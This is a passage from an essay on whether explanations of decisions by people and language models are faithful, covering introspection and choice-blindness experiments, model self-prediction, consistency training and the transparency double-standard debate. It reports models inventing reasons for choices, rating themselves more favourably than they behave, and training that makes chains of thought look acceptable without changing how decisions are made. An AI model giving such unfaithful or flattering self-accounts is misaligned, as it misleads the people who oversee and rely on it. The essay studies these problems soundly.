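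This weakens Lindsey's evidence but doesn't show that models can't introspect, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A model that detects something odd about its state has some information about it, just as someone can feel unwell without knowing the cause. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention, and others that affect where in the text the model locates it. When the researchers switched off the first kind, supplying the correct position did not restore the model's ability to report the intervention. A model therefore seems to need more than information about an intervention to report it.

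Noticing a planted concept is also much simpler than explaining a decision. Even if Claude can detect "dust", we don't know whether it could detect the influence of a candidate's gender on its choice of a nurse. Lindsey warns that the details Claude adds, such as how an injected thought feels, may be made up.

### When the explainer is wrong about the choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a form of choice blindness on both people and models. He asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot replies in each of 20 trials. In four of those trials, the next page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They failed to point out 91 per cent of the swaps. One participant chose a sensible reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a reply that called Lucifer a planet.

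Wu then asked 15 language models to choose between two replies, told them they had preferred the one they rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six 4 to 33 per cent of the time. On these figures, most of the models did far better than people.

But the models, unlike the people, could reread their original answers, including their reasons. When Wu had the models first give only the letter of their choice, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5 per cent of the false claims to accepting 51.7 per cent, even though it could still read the letter. Three other models also became significantly worse, but six still caught nearly every false claim. The deception also differed, because people saw the wrong text while the models read the wrong letter. The experiment shows that many models can check a claim against a written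 record, but it doesn't show that they know their own preferences better than people do.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied models' explanations of a choice they had not yet made. He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He later asked which one they had chosen.

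Every run had the same text up to that question, so the model was in the same internal state every time. Yet its answers were spread across the ten options when he asked. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software can then draw one at random. If one run produced 7 and another 3, the difference came from that draw. The earlier state might have made 7 likely, but it could not have contained a secret choice of 7 in one run and 3 in the other.

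Once a number had appeared in the conversation, the models treated it as their choice. When Shkolnikov asked again, they favoured the same number in about 99 per cent of cases, and when he asked for a reason, they explained that number. In another version, he told the models in advance that they had secretly chosen option 8 because it was even, and they later gave that reason. The models could therefore repeat a reason they had been given, but they also explained a choice when they had not been given a reason.

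Shkolnikov gives no percentage for the explanations, and he scored them by the number they named, not by whether the reason was true. The explanation that a model chose 7 because 7 seems random may be correct about why 7 was a likely answer. But it can't explain why the model produced 7 and not 3 in this run, because the random draw determined that. The explanation is unfaithful if it presents the reason as one the model had in mind when it replied "DONE".

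This resembles choice blindness, in that the explanation fits whatever choice appears to have been made. People shown the wrong photograph defended it, and the models defended whichever number had come up. But the people had really chosen a face and could in principle have remembered it, whereas the models had made no earlier choice.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more like swapping a photograph. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude was evidently using some trace of its earlier state as well as the text of the conversation, and Lindsey could fool it by changing that trace. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

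Shkolnikov could show that no secret choice existed because he could return a model to exactly the same state and ask again. Some people who explain a choice may also have had no settled preference until someone asked for one, but nobody can return a person to an earlier state to check.

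## What are explanations for, besides reporting causes?

A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, notes that people who correctly answer that the ball costs 5p often can't say why this is right until they have thought about it. They may then point out that the bat must cost £1.05, which brings the total to £1.10. This reasoning may have played no part in how they reached the answer, but it shows that the answer is correct.

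An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. It may justify a decision to other people, teach something to the person who gives it, or commit her to acting on the reason she gave.

### Justifying a decision to others

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that the function of reasoning is to persuade others with arguments and to evaluate theirs, much as Haidt had argued about moral reasoning. Most people assume that reasoning exists to improve knowledge and decisions, but Mercier and Sperber point to evidence that it often distorts beliefs and leads to poor decisions, which would be odd if it had evolved to prevent them. Skill in argument is useful because people depend heavily on what they are told by others, who may mislead them.

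On one view, when a colleague asks an interviewer why she rejected a candidate, her reply is a justification, meaning reasons that support the decision whether or not they caused it. A justification can succeed even if it is unfaithful. If she says the candidate's answers were vague, the colleague can listen to a recording, judge whether they were, and consider whether that matters for the job, without knowing what caused her decision.

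Having to justify a decision can also change it. In a commentary published with Cushman's paper, Altay and Mercier describe a 1989 study in which people who had to justify their choices made worse ones because logically irrelevant features influenced them. The participants thought these choices were easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism. In a study from 2000, asking for reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, in line with each society's values.

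In these studies, expecting to give reasons helped produce people's decisions, so they did not simply decide first and look for reasons later. Someone who chose the compromise and praised its balance may have named a feature that influenced her, but her explanation would still leave out her wish for a choice she could defend.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people now also use it to reflect and to make important decisions. If so, the reasons people give are sometimes the ones they acted on, though we can't infer how often from what reasoning evolved for.

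### Learning from one's own behaviour

Cushman thinks that invented reasons can benefit the person who invents them, even without an audience. When people act rationally, they work out what to do from their beliefs and desires. People who rationalise reverse this order. After acting, they work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them.

Inferring a desire from an action seems to add a second mistake when the action was itself a mistake. Someone who wants a biscuit, knows the biscuits are in the kitchen and walks into the living room should not conclude that she never wanted one. But Cushman points out that much behaviour comes from neither reasoning nor error. Instincts, habits and social norms also guide it, and he argues that evolution, experience and culture have made them useful on the whole.

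In one of Cushman's examples, an infant crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because heights are dangerous, the explanation is false, but heights are in fact dangerous. In another example, a taboo in Fiji forbids pregnant and nursing women certain seafood. Most of it is toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, though the women who observe the taboo don't know exactly why. A woman who decided that she avoided the seafood because it was dangerous could work out that she should also keep it from her baby and from sick people, which the taboo doesn't tell her to do. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

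People could invent any number of reasons, so they need some way to choose a good one. Someone who recoils from a snake might suppose that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people choose between such beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule would recommend:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The left side is the probability of the belief given the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Anyone who held either belief would recoil, so P(action | belief) is high for both. But if she initially gives biting snakes a probability of 1 in 5 and snakes with crossbows a probability of 1 in a million, biting remains 200,000 times more probable.

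Her conclusion is wrong as an account of why she recoiled, because her instinct would have made her recoil whatever she believed. But an unfaithful explanation can still lead to a true belief. Hers works better as an inference about snakes, because evolution is more likely to have given people an instinct to avoid dangerous things than harmless ones.

### Objections to Cushman

Stafford, in another commentary on Cushman's paper, argues that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence for rationalisation. In one experiment Cushman relies on, researchers told people they had subliminally chosen one of two holiday destinations, though the choice was random. People then liked the "chosen" destination more, but only by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that people have little to learn from a random choice, so his theory predicts a small effect, and that the effect should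 be larger when a real intuition draws someone to a destination such as Greece. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the standard experiments can't provide much support for his theory either.

Altay and Mercier think that rationalisation mainly protects people's reputations. They cite evidence that people rationalise less when they act in private, and that rationalising often leaves them with less accurate beliefs, such as that a boring task was not so boring. They also argue that other animals have instincts but don't rationalise. This is doubtful, because Cushman cites a study in which non-human primates also came to value things more after choosing them. The effect of an audience is harder for Cushman to explain. He concedes that some rationalisation is self-serving and that this kind generally makes reasoning worse, but he maintains that the same mechanism, or a similar one, can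 also improve reasoning.

Even useful instincts can produce false beliefs when people rationalise them. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka imagine someone who feels vaguely inclined to walk the dog by the road rather than the river, and decides that the river must be dangerous. The next day the walker has both the original inclination and the new fear. If the walker rationalises again each day, the fear could grow far out of proportion to the actual danger. They also found that people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, though the child's circumstances were the same.

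Weinberg and Weinberg raise the objection that bears most directly on faithfulness. They describe a worker who saves little for retirement because his older colleagues do, but who invents some other reason for it. His colleagues can afford to save less because they have more generous pensions. If he knew he was copying them, he could easily notice this difference, but his invented reason hides it. Cushman accepts that norms and instincts may go out of date faster than they once did. A false explanation is most useful when the behaviour it explains is sound, but someone who doesn't know where the behaviour came from will find it hard to tell whether it is sound.

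### Living up to a stated reason

Victoria McGeer and other philosophers have argued that when people say what they believe or want, they are often committing themselves as well as reporting their state of mind. If someone says she believes the shop is shut, others expect her not to walk there for milk, and may criticise her if she does. She therefore has a motive to make her behaviour fit her words. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

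Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, uses mindshaping to answer the claim that human decisions are just as opaque as machine decisions because people also invent reasons. He accepts that people invent reasons, but argues that giving a reason can change how they decide later. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and says it was because he lacked experience, although the real cause was something else. Giving that reason commits her to it, and her colleagues may object if she then hires someone equally inexperienced, so she starts to take experience into account. She can't change why she rejected the first applicant, but she can make experience a real cause of her later decisions, which makes her explanation a better guide to what she will do.

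Peters contrasts her with a pair of programs, one that makes decisions and another, like LIME, that explains them. Suppose the first predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and relies on their ethnicity, while the second attributes the predictions to their age, which correlates with ethnicity in the records. The explaining program has no influence on the predicting one, so its explanation will stay wrong until a person corrects it. Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, even when the original explanation was inaccurate. He limits the claim to some decisions because people don't always act in line with the explanations they give.

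He also warns that people may trust explanations from machines without good reason. A patient who hears a doctor's reasons assumes the doctor will stand by them in similar cases, and may assume the same of a program that gives reasons in the same style.

The argument is plausible, but a new cause does not necessarily replace the old one. Peters himself says that the force of the commitment can "merge with" that of the original cause. An interviewer who has blamed vague answers may start marking candidates down for vagueness while still marking them down for foreign accents. Her explanation would then name a real cause but leave out the other, and her colleagues can hold her only to the reason she gave.

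### Do people act on the reasons they give?

Some of the best evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. Peters recounts that people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. In a study of political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues, people who accepted a reversed answer as their own often still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

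These results show that a choice or opinion can last, but not that the stated reason later caused anything. Someone who praised a woman's earrings may choose her again because her face is now familiar, without paying more attention to earrings in general.

A study by Uhlmann and colleagues (2009), which Tierney and Uhlmann describe in their commentary on Cushman, comes closer. Participants considered a dilemma about sacrificing some people, and the race of the victims influenced which moral principle they endorsed. They then applied the same principle to a second dilemma with victims of another race. This supports Peters's claim that stated reasons can become causes, because a principle adopted partly because of race guided the second judgement. But the principle also concealed the influence of race, and Tierney and Uhlmann reasonably doubt that applying such a principle to later cases improves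 anyone's reasoning.

Peters argues more generally that if people often broke the commitments they make by giving reasons, others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, and that such accusations are fairly rare. But an observer needs to see several similar decisions to notice an inconsistency, and a rejected applicant usually sees only one. The argument is more convincing for judges and doctors whose colleagues review their work.

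To test directly whether explaining a choice changes later ones, researchers could ask randomly selected people to explain a choice, then measure whether the reason they gave counted for more in their later choices. The home-rental experiment by Morris and colleagues already provides a way to measure how much a reason counts. If a renter who had been tricked into praising a kitchen gave kitchens more weight in her next 50 choices, her report would have changed how she decides.

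### Do language models lack this effect?

Peters was writing about programs that explain the decisions of other programs. A language model writes both its decisions and its explanations, and a reason it has given stays in the conversation, where it can influence later answers. Shkolnikov's models, for example, almost always stuck to a number once they had named it as their secret choice.

However, repeating an earlier answer is easier than applying a reason to a new case. To test whether models apply the reasons they give, researchers could give a model a series of loan applications in one conversation and ask it to explain its first decision in only half of the runs. If the model cites low income and applies that reason, income should affect its later decisions more than in the runs without an explanation.

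A recruiter who gives a reason on Monday can remember it on Tuesday, and so can her colleagues. A language model starts each new conversation without the text of earlier ones, so it has no earlier reasons to live up to unless the software supplies that text again or the developer has used it to train the model.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows that a good explanation in one conversation may reveal little about a model's judgement in others. Lee gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, which made it easy to mistake for an adult's. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked each model to explain its guesses.

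DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. But when the models saw the answers without any background, it was the least accurate, with 23 per cent of its matches correct, and the most confident, with an average confidence of 88 per cent.

GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek than Claude Fable 5, which got 94 per cent right and so had fewer mistakes to acknowledge. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek, at 25 per cent, yet only 2 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotypes. Mentioning stereotypes evidently did not go with better judgement. However, the study used only three short texts, and it does not show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its explanations, because each conversation began afresh. Lee suggests revealing the truth and then showing the model the same answers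 in a new order within the same conversation, but did not try this.

### Descriptions that could fit any model

Even without a lasting commitment, a model's statements about itself might match its behaviour because it knows itself well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 models, counting three twice because they ran with and without extended reasoning. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushed back, and asked the model to predict these rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

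| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
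| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to have contained some information about how AI systems behave, but little about how the models differed from one another. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. When the questions only described the situation, the models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

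Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. The improvement did not extend broadly to other behaviour. In Peters's account, people's behaviour moves towards what they have said about themselves, but the models' behaviour could move away from a description that had been accurate.

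The study shows that a model's statement "I would not give way" is poor evidence of what it does in other conversations. Because the study measured predictions and behaviour separately, it can't show whether a model is less likely to give way after making that statement in the same conversation.

### Training behaviour to match the explanation

Developers could try to create the missing effect. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to be consistent with their own descriptions of themselves. One version of their proposal adjusts a model to make this quantity as large as possible:

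L(θ) + λ × average of φ

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, and L measures how well the model does at its ordinary training task. The term φ is 0 when the model's answers are consistent with one another and −1 when they are not. λ sets how much consistency counts.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The researchers would raise the income, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If it still rejects the application, the explanation fails and φ is −1. Training could correct this by teaching the model either to name the real cause, such as the applicant's postcode, or to base its decisions on income. Pres and colleagues call the first approach "self-description" and the second "self-alignment".

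Self-alignment resembles what Peters describes in people. Developers already use a version of it when they have a model rate its own summaries and train it to write more like the ones it rated highly. Pres and colleagues mention evidence that models often claim to behave better than they do, and suggest training models to match those claims. For chains of thought, though, researchers have mostly used consistency to evaluate models rather than to train them.

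A model can also be consistent without being good. Pres and colleagues warn that it might learn overcautious answers that never contradict one another, and cite a 2026 finding that consistency training can make models more inclined to agree with their users. Another problem, in the loan example, is that φ improves equally whether the explanation or the decisions change. A developer who wants to know how the model was already deciding has to keep the decisions fixed.

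Peters's contrast therefore holds for programs like LIME and, by default, for language models across conversations. It may not hold within a conversation, and training could weaken it further.

### Which uses need a faithful explanation?

Anyone who wants to repair a fault needs to know its cause. If a developer wrongly believed that the reoffending program relied on age, she might remove age from the records, and the program would go on using ethnicity.

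To predict behaviour, we need an explanation that correctly describes what would happen in new circumstances. The mistaken explanation about age would predict the program's decisions fairly well as long as age and ethnicity were correlated, but it would fail for prisoners who didn't fit the pattern. People can be an exception, because a recruiter may give a false reason for one decision and then begin to act on it. Her explanation can then predict her later decisions even though it was unfaithful to the first.

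Detecting bias is the most demanding use of explanations because they have to be complete as well as true. In the CV experiment by Macar and colleagues, "overqualified" may have been a real reason for a rejection, but it left out the influence of the candidate's name.

Checking whether an answer can be defended does not require a faithful account of how it was reached. A teacher can check a pupil's proof without knowing how the pupil found it, and a second doctor can compare a recommended treatment with the evidence without knowing why the first doctor thought of it. The same is true when a language model writes the proof or recommends the treatment.

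A good defence of one decision doesn't show that the person who made it treats everyone alike. An employer may be entitled to reject a candidate for vague answers. But if the interviewer forgives equally vague answers from people with a local accent, the rejected candidate still has a complaint, and the interviewer's justification won't reveal the unequal treatment.

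## Should machines be held to a stricter standard than people?

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. In fields such as law, medicine and finance, it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems even if they were less accurate.

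Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call it a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people who make the same decisions. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think the kind of explanation people give is good enough. In their view, regulators who demand more probably overestimate how transparent people are.

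A loan officer may form a view of an applicant within seconds, based partly on how well the applicant is dressed. According to one review, prejudicial news coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors. A judge who has already decided what would be fair may search past cases for a way to justify it. Even a judge who states how much each factor counted towards a sentence can't describe the mental process that set those weights. Appeals offer limited protection because higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

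### Explaining decisions by beliefs and desires

Zerilli and colleagues base their standard on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to explain what something does. Suppose Mary stays home on a Saturday night. From the physical stance, we explain this by the physics and chemistry of her body. From the design stance, we explain it by how the parts of her brain work together. From the intentional stance, we treat her as a rational agent and cite her belief that she spent too much last week and her desire to save for a home.

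People normally explain their actions from the intentional stance. A full record of Mary's brain activity would be useless to a friend who wondered why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should explain themselves at a similar level. A car insurer's program might tell a customer that he would have got the cheapest policy if he had done less of his driving at night. He can understand and use this without knowing the program's internal numbers.

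Zerilli and colleagues are right about how much detail an explanation needs, and faithfulness does not require more. But an explanation at that level can still be false. If Mary really stayed in to avoid someone, "she wanted to save money" is false because it gives the wrong reason, whatever it omits about her brain. They tend to treat missing detail and false reasons as one problem. It rarely matters that nobody can describe the brain processes behind a decision, but it often matters when people give reasons that did not influence what they decided.

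Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) point out in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that Dennett allows us to attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so helps us predict its behaviour reliably. Anyone who relied on GPT-3.5's reasons for preferring one nursing candidate, for example, would not have expected its preference to reverse when researchers swapped the candidates' genders. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires can therefore fail Dennett's standard as well as the standard of faithfulness.

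### Is equal opacity acceptable opacity?

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the case made by Zerilli and colleagues as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than people when they make decisions.
2. If they are no less transparent than people, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

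The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to challenge. Peters would dispute the first premise for some decisions, because people who give a reason often start to act on it. The experiments on rental homes also suggest that people can report visible influences on their choices quite accurately. Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second.

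The second premise needs a further assumption, that people are transparent enough. Suppose a hospital finds that its nurses wash their hands as often as its surgeons do. It can't conclude that the nurses wash their hands often enough, because the surgeons may not be washing theirs often enough. Similarly, if people and machines are equally opaque, we could accept the opacity of both, demand more transparency from both, or look for safeguards that suit each.

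Zerilli and colleagues could reply that we already accept human opacity, since we let people make important decisions. But for most of history, only people could make them. We may also accept human opacity because people have something that machines lack, which is Hill's main point.

Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are relatively stable and safe. They evolved slowly and are fairly similar from person to person, so we have a good idea of what they lead to even though we can't see them. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes. In an example associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine fulfills its instructions in a strange way, by turning the universe into paper clips. No human would choose to do that, however obscure their motives. The machine might also give plausible reasons for its decisions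 along the way, which would hide the danger.

Hill's other example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an opaque system may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. An employer who knows that interviewers mark down candidates with foreign accents can check for it. A program might penalise some combination of hobbies, postcodes and gaps in employment that nobody has thought to check.

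Hill denies that this is prejudice against machines. In Hill's view, the same standard applies to everyone, and machines have to be more transparent because their hidden processes are less predictable. Hill argues that if a new kind of human evolved as quickly as AI, in equally varied conditions and with as little concern for the rest of us, we should not entrust decisions to them either.

This is a good answer to the claim that equal transparency deserves equal trust, but Hill is too generous to people. Human motives have led to persecution and war, and a predictable prejudice still harms its victims. Interviewers may also each have different biases, while every copy of a given model has the same internal numbers, so a fault that testers find in one copy is present in all of them. Hill's argument is most convincing for new systems in unfamiliar situations, and less so for a program that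 has sorted the same kind of application unchanged for years.

It also supports a demand for safety more directly than a demand for explanation. An explanation can help show that a system is safe, but so can a long record of tests. Explanations become more important when the system will face situations that nobody can test in advance.

### Does it matter who decides, or only what is at stake?

Zerilli and colleagues think that standards of transparency should depend on the stakes. A parole decision needs regular independent review, whether a person or a machine makes it, while a system that ranks web pages may only need to be certified beforehand. They consider three reasons for treating machines differently and reject all of them.

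One argument for a stricter standard is that a single program can make decisions about millions of people. Critics reply that a national supreme court does too, and that a larger effect only means the stakes are higher. Nor does replacing people with a program necessarily increase the number of false explanations. If 2,000 interviewers each make 50 decisions a year and explain 10 per cent of them unfaithfully, each gives five false explanations, or 10,000 in total. A program that made all 100,000 decisions with the same failure rate would also give 10,000. However, the interviewers' hidden biases would partly differ, so a candidate whom one of them rejected unfairly might succeed with another. The program could reject the same candidate everywhere, for the same undisclosed reason.

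Another argument for a stricter standard is that we can dismiss, fine or imprison people for bad decisions but can't punish a program. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats only because they have motives to behave badly, which machines lack. Their reply is incomplete, because a program can do harm without a bad motive, and the person it harms still needs someone to answer for it. That need is a reason to hold the developer or the employer responsible, though, and they may need a faithful explanation to find out what went wrong.

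The remaining reason for a stricter standard is that people often decide in committees, where they have to defend their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the request included "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. They admit that a queue is not a public committee. Their better point is that it is unfair to compare a committee with one machine, because a committee is also more transparent than one person.

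They concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there is little point in adopting machines that decide no better than we do. This is a good reason to demand more accuracy and fairness from machines, but less clearly a reason to demand better explanations, because a machine could be more accurate than any doctor without being easier to understand.

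### When beliefs and desires don't explain enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that machines should be held to a higher standard when a design flaw makes a system malfunction, and when a system works properly but we can't match its decisions to any beliefs or reasons.

Their example of a malfunction is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This description omits what investigators most needed to know, which is that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, whereas a safer design would not have let one bad reading cause a disaster.

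We sometimes need design explanations for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, we explain the swearing by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that an algorithm's design is usually easier to discover and change than a brain's, not that only machines need such explanations. Because we control an algorithm's design, we are more responsible for what the algorithm does than for what other people do.

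They conclude from this that, by default, we should make decisions as transparent as we reasonably can. Under this rule, we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people, since we can often make algorithms more transparent. The rule has exceptions, for example when it would keep a powerful but opaque system from making a breakthrough.

For systems that match no human reasons, they describe a neural network that recognises dogs in pictures. It starts with 1,200 numbers, each representing the colour of a pixel, and combines them into more complicated features. One of these might be

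x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the colours of particular pixels. If this feature decides whether the network reports a dog, no ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", describes what the network relied on. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a "proper black box". An explainer such as LIME might offer an approximation in familiar terms, but we could not check that it was faithful, because we don't know what the original feature means. They conclude that we have to fall back on the design.

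The Boeing case shows that explanations in terms of beliefs are sometimes inadequate, but it doesn't show that machines should generally be held to a stricter standard than people. An engineer investigating a crash is asking a different question from a customer who wants to know why her insurance is expensive. If a human pilot had caused the crash, investigators would have wanted to know about his eyesight and his medication as well as his beliefs.

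The dog example is more troubling for Zerilli and colleagues, because the explanation they recommend may not exist. But a design explanation may not help much either, since someone who can't understand one formula will learn little from millions of them. If a decision requires reasons that people can assess, it may be better not to use such a system, as the House of Lords committee proposed. Language models, by contrast, readily give reasons in terms of beliefs and goals, and the difficulty is finding out whether those reasons are true.

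### Why judges seem easier to understand than algorithms

People may worry more about opaque machines partly because they overestimate how well they understand one another. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), tested this in three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Participants read about either a person or an algorithm making a decision. In one experiment the decision was whether a prisoner was likely to reoffend, in another how well a job applicant had done in a video interview, and in the third whether a scan showed osteoarthritis.

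Half of the participants rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The others had to explain the process in detail first. Earlier research had found that people often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

| Who decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
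|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm assessing scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who were not asked to explain rated their understanding of the person 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had tried to explain, the gap was 0.2 points for prisoners, 0.3 for scans and 0.8 for interviews.

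Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that other people do it the same way, but are less inclined to assume this about an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told some of another 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge who will reoffend, and told the rest that it is very difficult. Participants rated their understanding of the judge or the algorithm before and after trying to explain it. Among those told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, they fell by 0.48 and 0.91. The message affected how well participants thought they understood the judge, but had little effect on how well they thought they understood the algorithm.

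In another experiment with 400 people, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. This reduced the fall in ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. The fall for the algorithm hardly changed, at 0.51 without the exercise and 0.65 with it.

These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not how well they actually understood it. Someone who can't describe how a judge thinks may still predict the judge's decisions better than an algorithm's. The participants also knew nothing about the particular judge or program, and Bonezzi and colleagues caution that having such information might weaken or strengthen the illusion.

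The demand for transparent machines could be right even if it comes partly from an illusion. People who discovered that they didn't understand judges might reasonably ask judges to explain more. Bonezzi and colleagues instead suggest that holding accurate algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people may harm society. The journalist Emma Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, replies that this depends on evidence that the algorithms are more accurate in hiring, health care and sentencing. She adds that people may trust judges because of their long and competitive careers, and that a good track record could earn an algorithm the same trust.

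### Cross-examination, training and inspection

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that they are asking more of a chain of thought than we normally ask of a person, even though people rationalise too. They give three reasons, which concern what we can check, how models learn and what we may look at.

When a person makes an important decision, we can compare their explanation with other evidence, such as official documents and professional licences. For example, we can check a doctor's account of a diagnosis against test results, notes and the accounts of colleagues who saw the patient. People often rely on a language model's chain of thought without any such check.

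This reason fails when a human decision leaves no record. If a landlord turns down a tenant after a short phone call, there may be nothing to compare with the landlord's explanation. Even a good record may confirm the facts he cites without showing that they led to his decision.

A model can also be easier to check than a person, because we can change one detail of an application and run the model again, and it won't remember the earlier version. The argument is therefore a sound criticism of people who trust a chain of thought without checking it, but it doesn't show that models are harder to check than people.

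A better argument for Barez and colleagues' position is that training can separate a model's stated reasoning from the reasoning that produces its answers, whether or not the developer intends it. People don't normally learn to separate what they think from what they say they think. But if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing how it decides.

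People face similar pressure. A recruiter who knows that some reasons for rejecting a candidate are unlawful has an incentive to give others, and a politician may practise giving acceptable reasons for decades. The pressure on models is of the same kind but substantially stronger, because training can act directly on what a model writes and affects every copy of it. The argument does not apply to a model that has never been under such pressure, but users can seldom tell whether a model has been, so it is sensible to check what it writes against evidence other than its own account.

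The third reason is that law and morality prevent us from examining people's thoughts at will, for example with brain recordings or lie detectors, while nothing comparable protects a model. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people have a right to privacy and machines do not. We may therefore have to accept a person's word when we could look inside a machine instead of relying on its word.

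People who are allowed to inspect a model's internal activity may still be unable to understand it. Barez and colleagues concede that changing this activity can have unintended effects on meaning, that the most detailed methods often don't scale to large models, and that methods that need less computation reveal only rough patterns or correlations. Even experts can find the results hard to interpret. A bank that rents a model from another company may have no access to the model's internal activity. If inspection is unreliable or impossible, the bank can't use it to confirm the model's explanation and has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

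Inspection also takes effort, and we aren't obliged to inspect something just because we're allowed to. Nobody would think a program that recommends films worth inspecting, but a court might reasonably refuse to use a model that helps decide who gets parole if nobody could inspect it.

### Asking for a justification instead

Some philosophers would ask for what they call justifiability instead of transparency. A system is justifiable if it helps people understand why its decision is correct, whether or not it reveals how it reached the decision. They imagine one program that makes a recommendation, another that produces an argument for it, and a person who weighs the argument and makes the final decision.

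In one example, a program recommends palliative care for a man with advanced cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. He cares more about enjoying food than about living longer, so it would help him to hear that chemotherapy would probably ruin that enjoyment. Learning that the program used his ethnic group would not help him decide whether it was right, because ethnic group was only a rough statistical guide to facts like these.

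These philosophers argue that justifications also serve the other purposes of transparency, such as treating similar cases alike, helping people plan, letting them challenge decisions and earning trust. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* makes the related argument that, in law, only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, because a person's real motives are hidden too.

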